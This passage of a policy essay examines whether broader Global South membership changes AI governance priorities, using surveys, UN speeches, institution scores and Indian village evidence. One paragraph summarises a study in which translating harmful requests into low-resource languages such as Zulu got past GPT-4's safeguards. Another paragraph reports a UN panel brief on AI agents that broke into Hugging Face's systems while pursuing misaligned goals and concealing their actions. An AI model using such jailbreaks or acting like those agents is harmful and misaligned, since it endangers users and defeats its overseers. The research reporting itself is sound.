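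Emigration affects these bodies differently. The UN can appoint an emigrant such as Adji Bousso Dieng, who works at Princeton, and still benefit from her knowledge of Senegal. A national standards committee usually needs people at home who can attend its meetings, and a safety institute needs staff. Okolo and Raji list Bangalore, Lagos and São Paulo among emerging AI centers, which is a sign of movement in the other direction. A permanent, well-paid job at a national institute might keep researchers at home, but membership of an international body will not do so by itself.

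### Do Southern governments care about AI safety?

A common explanation for the Global South's absence is that its governments consider AI safety a low priority, and some evidence supports this. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Most African countries still have no national AI strategy, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*. Brazil has set aside very little of its large AI budget for oversight.

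However, low priority cannot explain why Southern governments are absent from a body that never invited applications. When Britain invited Southern governments to Bletchley Park, 12 attended and endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm. Southern governments also bargained over the UN panel and Dialogue. In June 2025, the Group of 77 and China said they could not support the draft terms for the two bodies and asked for more help with national AI policies and laws, according to Global Partners Digital (2025).

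Written submissions to the Dialogue are weaker evidence. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But Asia includes Japan and South Korea, and civil society sent more submissions than any other group, so the figure shows little about what Southern governments want.

The claim therefore seems partly right about how these governments rank their concerns but mostly wrong about why they are absent. It is stronger for SC 42, where a government that cared more could pay for experts without waiting for an invitation. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that evaluation capacity develops when someone pays for evaluations. A 2024 British government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom. If governments in the South spent more on oversight, they would eventually have more people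 to send abroad.

### Matching remedies to barriers

| Barrier | Remedy | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| No route to membership | Published criteria and regional seats | The Network |
| Late invitation | Early drafts, with written replies to comments | Summits |
| Sensitive results | Graded access, so that secrecy covers only the riskiest tests | The Network |
| Visas | Early invitations, a second site and full online participation | Conferences and summits |
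| Travel costs | Tickets that the host books and pays for | Summits and panel meetings |
| Too many forums | Bloc negotiators who divide up the topics | The UN and WAICO |
| English | Translated drafts and interpretation | The UN bodies |
| Computing power and model access | Access for several years, with the right to publish | The Network |
| Few available specialists | Paid working time and shared editorships | SC 42 |

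Travel grants would help the Network least, because its members run most of their tests from their own offices. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a trial. This would suit Kenya, which has already written useful tasks. It could lead a trial on mobile-money fraud without seeing anything about biological weapons. Regional seats would help countries that will never have an institute, although someone would still have to pay for a regional team.

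Quotas would work poorly in SC 42 because national bodies choose their own experts and the committee cannot appoint an editor whose employer will not release them. Remote attendance is already common there, so the main constraint is experts' time. A fund that paid the salaries of two Ugandan specialists for the four years it takes to write a major standard would probably achieve more than sending ten people to a plenary. Codex travel grants likewise increased attendance more than they increased involvement in drafting.

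Reserved seats and paired chairs work better in a scientific panel, because officials choose individuals from a large pool. The UN could go further by requiring some members from each region to work in that region, so that more of the prestige and contacts go to Southern universities. Those members would need research assistants, since a professor with a heavy teaching load cannot match a colleague who has a large laboratory. Travel money still helps with in-person meetings, but the shrinking IPCC trust fund shows the danger of relying on a few voluntary donors.

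How organizers pay for travel also affects who can attend. *Bringing together African & European research communities with an inclusive astronomy conference* (2024) describes a meeting whose host university booked flights and rooms directly, because many African participants could not pay first and claim the money back. A fund that only reimburses travel would have excluded some of them. The organizers had to buy some tickets before the visas were ready, since fares would otherwise have risen too high. One participant got a visa two days before leaving.

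AI could help small delegations read and translate documents. Foloppe concludes that AI could make these delegations more effective if their diplomats learned to use it and could keep their data safe. But large delegations can use the same tools and have more staff to act on the results. A small ministry would also need to be careful about giving its negotiating position to a chatbot run by a foreign company.

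Countries in the Global South need different kinds of help. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) treats Pacific and Caribbean island states as a distinct type. India has hundreds of potential evaluators and mainly needs a way into the Network. Dominica has nobody to use computing power, so it would benefit more from a negotiator shared with other Caribbean states.

### MAP-AI

One program, Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI), has tried to address several of these barriers together. It is a joint project of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics and civil society groups. MAP-AI paid for about four dozen academics and civil society experts to travel to the New Delhi summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*.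 At the average price of a Codex trip, that would have cost about $220,000.

Nearly 300 people attended MAP-AI's forum on February 16, and more than 400, including officials and company staff, came to a public meeting the next day. India recognized the second meeting as an official satellite event. By then, however, the text of the summit declaration was almost final, so the grants that brought people to New Delhi could not give them a role in drafting it. MAP-AI had also held earlier events in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town and elsewhere, but it published the resulting recommendations only at the summit.

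*Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (Tewari, 2026) announced three working groups for the next phase, which would meet online every month from October 2026 to June 2027. They cover safe and trusted AI, global governance, and infrastructure, and the first group may propose good practice for safety institutes. The proposals are meant for the UN Dialogue in May and the Geneva summit in June. Each group has one co-lead from an organization in India, Brazil or South Africa and one from an organization based in Washington or London.

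Online meetings avoid visas and airfares, and an early start gives the groups a chance to influence a draft. But members are volunteers, so the program again favors people whose employers can spare them. A small stipend for those without such support would address this and cost far less than another round of flights. The organizers of the Dialogue and the summit would also have to say when they need proposals and explain what they did with them. Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026) similarly calls for a public record of how contributions affect decisions. Without one, volunteers could spend nine months on a proposal without learning whether anyone read it.

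## Does broader membership change which risks come first?

Paying for editors, translators and plane tickets makes more sense if the new participants change what a body works on. One testable version of this idea is that a body with more Southern members ranks AI risks differently than the same body would with fewer, given the same task at the same time.

Broader membership would not change which risks come first if Southern and Northern members wanted the same things, or if Southern members wanted something else but could not get it onto the agenda. Discussing more subjects is also not enough to change priorities. If a panel takes up farming but spends as much time as before on loss of control, its first concern is the same. Attention to catastrophic risk is diluted only if that risk loses time, staff or prominence.

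### The case for more members

The simplest argument that broader membership would change priorities is that new members would bring different information. Adan points out that Southern countries have expertise from their work in the AI supply chain, such as gathering and labeling data, and have faced problems that are less common in rich countries. Segun and colleagues worry that the most influential states concentrate on the technical side of safety and may overlook social and economic harm.

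Local knowledge can also matter for severe risks. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little digital text, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got harmful answers to 79 percent of the requests, compared with under 1 percent in English. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the UN panel's November 2026 brief still found that users can bypass safeguards more easily in some such languages, according to the UN Innovation Network. Attackers anywhere can use translation tools, so a weakness in Zulu also endangers people who don't speak it. However, the three researchers worked at an American university and used machine translation, so finding this weakness did not require Southern representation.

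A second argument is that rules work only where governments follow them. Adan expects AI capabilities to spread as development gets cheaper, and gives the example of software that could help someone design a biological weapon. If a single country fails to stop its publication, every other country is exposed. Even someone who cares only about catastrophic risks therefore has a reason to want most governments involved eventually. Adan adds that governments left out early may see rules against the spread of technology as holding back their development.

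Before the Bletchley Park summit, Adan also warned that excluded countries might join rival coalitions. The founding of WAICO, a Chinese-led body, less than three years later seems to support her, but Brazil and Indonesia joined it even though they had attended the summit.

The third argument is about legitimacy. Fernández (2026), in *Can Multilateralism’s Legitimacy Crisis Be Fixed with More Representation?*, rejects the idea that more representation must reduce effectiveness. Her main example is the 2008 financial crisis, when the G7 proved too narrow and leaders turned to the G20. This shows that a body must include the countries it needs to solve its problem, which in 2008 included China, India and Brazil, but it is weaker evidence for adding smaller countries such as Lesotho. Legitimacy could also make governments more willing to accept a ranking of risks, even if the ranking stays the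 same.

### The case for a narrow focus

Adan accepts that small groups usually agree faster and that few countries host the leading developers. An agreement between the United States and China to limit the most dangerous systems would reduce much of the danger for now, whatever the other 191 UN members did.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives a more precise reason for a narrow agenda. Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore who was the principal researcher for the UN's Advisory Body, argues that the world lacks a set of red lines, above all for AI that people could neither control nor contain. Governments can deal with bias and much of ordinary safety by ensuring that existing human rights norms and product liability laws apply to AI. On this view, a global body that spends its year on bias neglects setting global red lines, which national courts can't do.

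That division of labor works better in countries whose courts and regulators can examine the AI system. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. A liability law does little for a farmer in Malawi if the developer is in California and nobody in Malawi can find out why the model failed.

Chesterman's argument is also about which subjects a body takes up rather than who its members are. In principle, a body of 193 states could negotiate a single red line while a group of ten spent its time on minor issues. Broader membership would change the subjects only if new members brought different priorities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the* (2025), from a Chinese-led group in a World Internet Conference program, with a Cambridge researcher as co-lead, lists differing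 priorities among the obstacles to cooperation but still recommends a system centered on the UN.

The summits are poor evidence that broader membership dilutes attention to severe risks, since those risks dropped out of the main declaration in Paris, where the Southern share of signatories was lowest.

### Fifteen institutions on one scale

The most systematic comparison comes from Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft dated a month before governments signed the WAICO agreement. They coded fifteen AI institutions and agreements from public documents. For each one, they scored the emphasis on seven families of principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

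orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can range from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. A separate breadth score ranges from 0, for a closed club, to 1, for a body open to every state.

| Institution or agreement | Group | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Chinese-led | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese-led | +1.5 | 1.00 |
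| BRICS statement | Other | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| African Union strategy | Other | +1.5 | 0.33 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Other | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Other | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| ASEAN guide | Other | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| Seoul summit | Western and allied | −0.5 | 0.55 |
| Bletchley Park summit | Western and allied | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Western and allied | −1.0 | 0.50 |
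| OECD principles | Western and allied | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| The Network | Western and allied | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Western and allied | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| Council of Europe convention | Western and allied | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| EU AI Act | Western and allied | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues use these scores to argue that WAICO fills a gap, because no established body combines open membership, the absence of a values test and a development-focused agenda. The scores also allow a rough test of whether bodies with broader membership have different priorities.

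The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 through 0 to +1. Mean orientation is −0.10 and mean breadth is 0.566. For each row, subtract the means and multiply the two differences. The products add up to 2.81. The squared differences add up to 26.10 for orientation and 1.16 for breadth, so:

r = 2.81 / √(26.10 × 1.16) ≈ 0.51

Bodies with broader membership thus lean moderately toward sovereignty and development, but the result depends on very few entries. Removing the two Chinese-led entries lowers r to 0.26, and removing UNESCO's recommendation as well lowers it to 0.08, which is practically no relationship.

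The group that leads an institution predicts its score much better than breadth of membership does. The eight Western and allied entries average −1.2, and the five other entries not led by China average +0.9. Breadth is also a poor measure of the Southern share of members. The African Union scores only 0.33 for breadth because its membership is regional, although nearly all its members are Southern by any definition. The correlation between score and Southern share is therefore probably stronger than 0.51.

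Even a strong relationship would not show that members change an institution's priorities, because founders usually choose the members and the purpose together. Britain picked both the guests and the subject for the Bletchley Park summit, and China offered open membership and a development agenda in the same announcement. WAICO's score cannot reflect its members' influence, because Guey and colleagues coded it from a proposal, before WAICO had any members.

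The index also has trouble detecting the change that worries critics of broad membership. It counts rights and safety equally and on the same side, so a body that dropped loss of control and took up discrimination would keep the same score. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the UN could get it by giving weight to both sides or to neither, though its high separate score for development suggests that it gives weight to both. The index also includes openness, which a body that admits everyone is likely to praise in its founding text, and this overlap may explain some of the correlation.

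Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently and that they have not yet tested how well independent coders agree. They also published predictions that others can check. So far, they appear to have been right that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and set no political condition for joining. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group formed around shared democratic values, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

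### What experts and the public worry about

New members can change a ranking only if they would rank risks differently in the first place. Surveys give a surprisingly unclear answer.

In August 2024, the UN's Advisory Body surveyed 348 AI experts in 68 countries. About seven in ten were concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. They were especially worried about damage to the reliability of information. The group was unusually international, but the pooled results can't show whether experts in Nairobi would rank the risks differently from experts in Boston. The UN also invited people largely through its own networks, which may have favored those already interested in global governance.

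Public opinion does not divide neatly between North and South either. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned. The share was about half in the United States, Italy and Brazil, but 16 percent in South Korea. Many people had no settled view. About half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya.

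A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57 percent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Respondents answered online, so in poorer countries they were probably wealthier and better educated than the general population.

The two public surveys suggest that many people in poorer countries hope for more from AI, but they do not establish that these people fear different things, because neither survey asked respondents to rank catastrophic risks against everyday ones. Someone in Lagos can be excited about AI and still consider loss of control the worst thing that could happen.

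### What governments said in September 2026

Speeches at the UN in September 2026 are better evidence of what governments want. The UN counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during that year's high-level week, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects eleven statements, eight of them from members of the Group of 77.

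| Government | Main point about AI |
|---|---|
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies that use AI agents |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| Barbados | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules |
| DR Congo | A fund for building capacity, and a link between AI and minerals such as cobalt |
| India | Each country's right to develop its own models and strategy |
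| Nigeria | AI's benefits for health, schools and farms, and a warning against "paranoia" |
| Pakistan | Support for taking calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but without gatekeeping |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa |

Access, development and a voice in the rules clearly come up more often than catastrophe. In the same week, Finland and Norway set a different priority when they appealed for control of frontier models. Their appeal called for tests before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. 22 leaders supported it at its launch, according to Norway's government.

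Pakistan's position shows that a country can care about both AI safety and development. Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar told the Security Council on September 23 that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology. His concern was who would decide how fast development goes, and who could use the best models in the meantime. He might accept a plan that slowed development but guaranteed access to useful systems, but would not accept one that only restricted exports.

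The eight governments also disagreed with one another. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to giving officials power over innovation, a position closer to Washington's than to Barbados's. Nigeria's vice president, delivering the president's speech, mentioned AI in war but refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Two months later, Barbados co-hosted a summit on AI safety that treated safety and development as one problem, since its stated aim was to close the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them.

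Adding Global South states to a body therefore has no single predictable effect. A committee that admitted Argentina and Nigeria might spend less time on severe risks, and one that admitted Barbados might spend more. Small islands got the 1.5°C limit into the Paris Agreement by repeating one demand for years, and the September speeches contain no equivalent demand on AI. The closest is a shared wish for access and a say in the rules, which concerns power as much as risk.

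Speeches are limited evidence because leaders write them partly for voters at home, and Jahangir and Hendrix chose a small number from a very large debate. Governments also rank risks differently from their citizens. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the police would use them against the opposition. A Ugandan delegate is unlikely to put that fear at the top of an international agenda.

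### Two scientific assessments with the same chair

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. The two groups published major assessments five months apart in 2026, and comparing these assessments is the closest thing in AI to comparing a narrower group with a broader one.

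| Subject | *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Its own chapter | A main risk of AI agents |
| Cyberattacks | Its own chapter | A long case study |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Its own chapter | A short entry among the gaps in evidence |
| Jobs | Its own chapter | Part of a section on the economy |
| Bias and privacy | Outside the focus | Part of a section on human rights |
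| Environment | Outside the focus | Part of a section on security and the environment |
| Languages and cultures | No chapter | A main theme |
| Children's safety | No chapter | A main theme |
| Uses in health, schools and farming | Brief mention | Its own section |

The UN panel has far more Southern members than the other report has Southern writers, and its members wrote much more about languages, inequality and development, which at first sight fits the claim. They describe machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". They also cite an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 Southern countries into sexual deepfakes.

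However, the mandates explain most of the difference. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) deliberately narrowed the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel. The first edition, from January 2025, had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. A largely Northern team wrote both editions and set these subjects aside when its brief changed.

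The advisory panels also differ less than the topics do. Of the 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues name as nominating advisers, 12 (41 percent) are on the Group of 77's list, compared with 48 percent of the UN panel. In a foreword, Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, but the chapters have the narrower focus.

A mandate probably also explains why the UN panel wrote so little about biological weapons. The General Assembly confined it to non-military AI, and the panel's members concluded that some risks from biological and chemical technology fall outside that mandate. They still noted that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous agents. Critics who fear dilution can cite this as a real example, but it resulted from the limits governments set before the panel had any members.

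Members' individual expertise had a more visible influence than their nationality. The estimate that more than 1,000 neglected languages already have the foundations for inclusion in AI comes from a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, the panel's Finnish member. Tuka Alhanai, its member from the United Arab Emirates, co-wrote another of the cited papers, on improving models in African languages. A panel of 40 members from the Global North could have covered languages well if it had included people like Korhonen, though such a panel might have had less reason to look for them.

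The best evidence against dilution is the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside a laboratory. Its members warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

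The second brief was about building AI capacity. According to Xinhua, the members argued that countries can avoid many risks by developing narrower systems for particular tasks, while ensuring that frontier models have effective safeguards before and during use. This advice serves both safety and development. Two briefs are too few to show how the members rank risks, and the timing of the first depended on an accident. The members have listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as possible later subjects. The fear of dilution would look better founded if briefs on these subjects displaced further work on AI agents.

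### Reserved leadership in Indian villages

Nobody has assigned seats in an AI body at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of membership from the effects of hosts, mandates and events. India has done something close to this with seats for women in village government.

A 1993 amendment to India's constitution reserved a third of village council seats and a third of council head positions for women. Officials used a lottery-like rule to choose which councils had to elect a woman as head. In West Bengal, for instance, they took every third council on an official list. Councils with and without a reserved headship were therefore similar beforehand, so the reservation is the most likely cause of any systematic differences between them afterward.

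Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan for *Women as Policy Makers* (2004). They inferred what women and men wanted from the requests and complaints each had brought to the councils, then compared what the councils had built and repaired.

| | Women's requests compared with men's | Effect of reserving the headship for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, West Bengal | More | About nine more new or repaired water facilities |
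| Drinking water, Rajasthan | More | Between two and three more |
| Roads, West Bengal | More | Better roads |
| Roads, Rajasthan | Fewer | Slightly worse roads |

The most convincing evidence is that roads improved only in the state where women had asked for them more than men did. If women heads had simply worked harder or had more money, roads should have improved in both states. Councils shifted their spending toward what women in their state wanted, so a rule about who leads changed which problems came first.

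Chattopadhyay and Duflo tested the effect of reserving the position of council head for women. Women held a third of the ordinary seats whether or not the headship was reserved, so the comparison does not measure the effect of holding an ordinary seat. For AI bodies, the result supports reserving posts as co-chair, convenor or editor much more than adding members. It is also consistent with Kenya's limited influence in the Network.

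A village head also has powers that few people in AI governance have. She can direct part of a budget to a well, and everyone can see whether it was built. The co-chair of the UN Dialogue writes a non-binding summary, and the head of an SC 42 working group needs agreement from experts whose employers want different things. Reserving a post in such bodies would probably have a smaller effect, and one that is harder to see.

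Women in each state also had measurable needs in common. Southern governments agree about access to AI but disagree about regulation and how seriously to take severe risks, so a co-chair from El Salvador has no shared Southern ranking of risks to act on.

Results in India also varied with local conditions. In *Tokenism or Agency?* (2008), Radu Ban and Vijayendra Rao found no general shift toward women's priorities in four southern states. Women heads did better where they had more political experience and where upper castes were less dominant. The parallel in AI is a delegate who has a seat but no staff or experience, on a body where a few companies and large states control most of the resources.

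AI bodies could run small experiments. The Network could draw lots to decide which member leads each strand of its next trial, then compare the tasks that different leaders choose. It has ten members and runs about one trial a year, so a clear answer would take a long time. The UN panel could learn something sooner by asking its 40 members to rank the main risks privately before discussing them, then publishing the average rankings by region and by workplace. The results would show whether its Southern and Northern members disagree about the risks, though not whether membership changes the panel's output.
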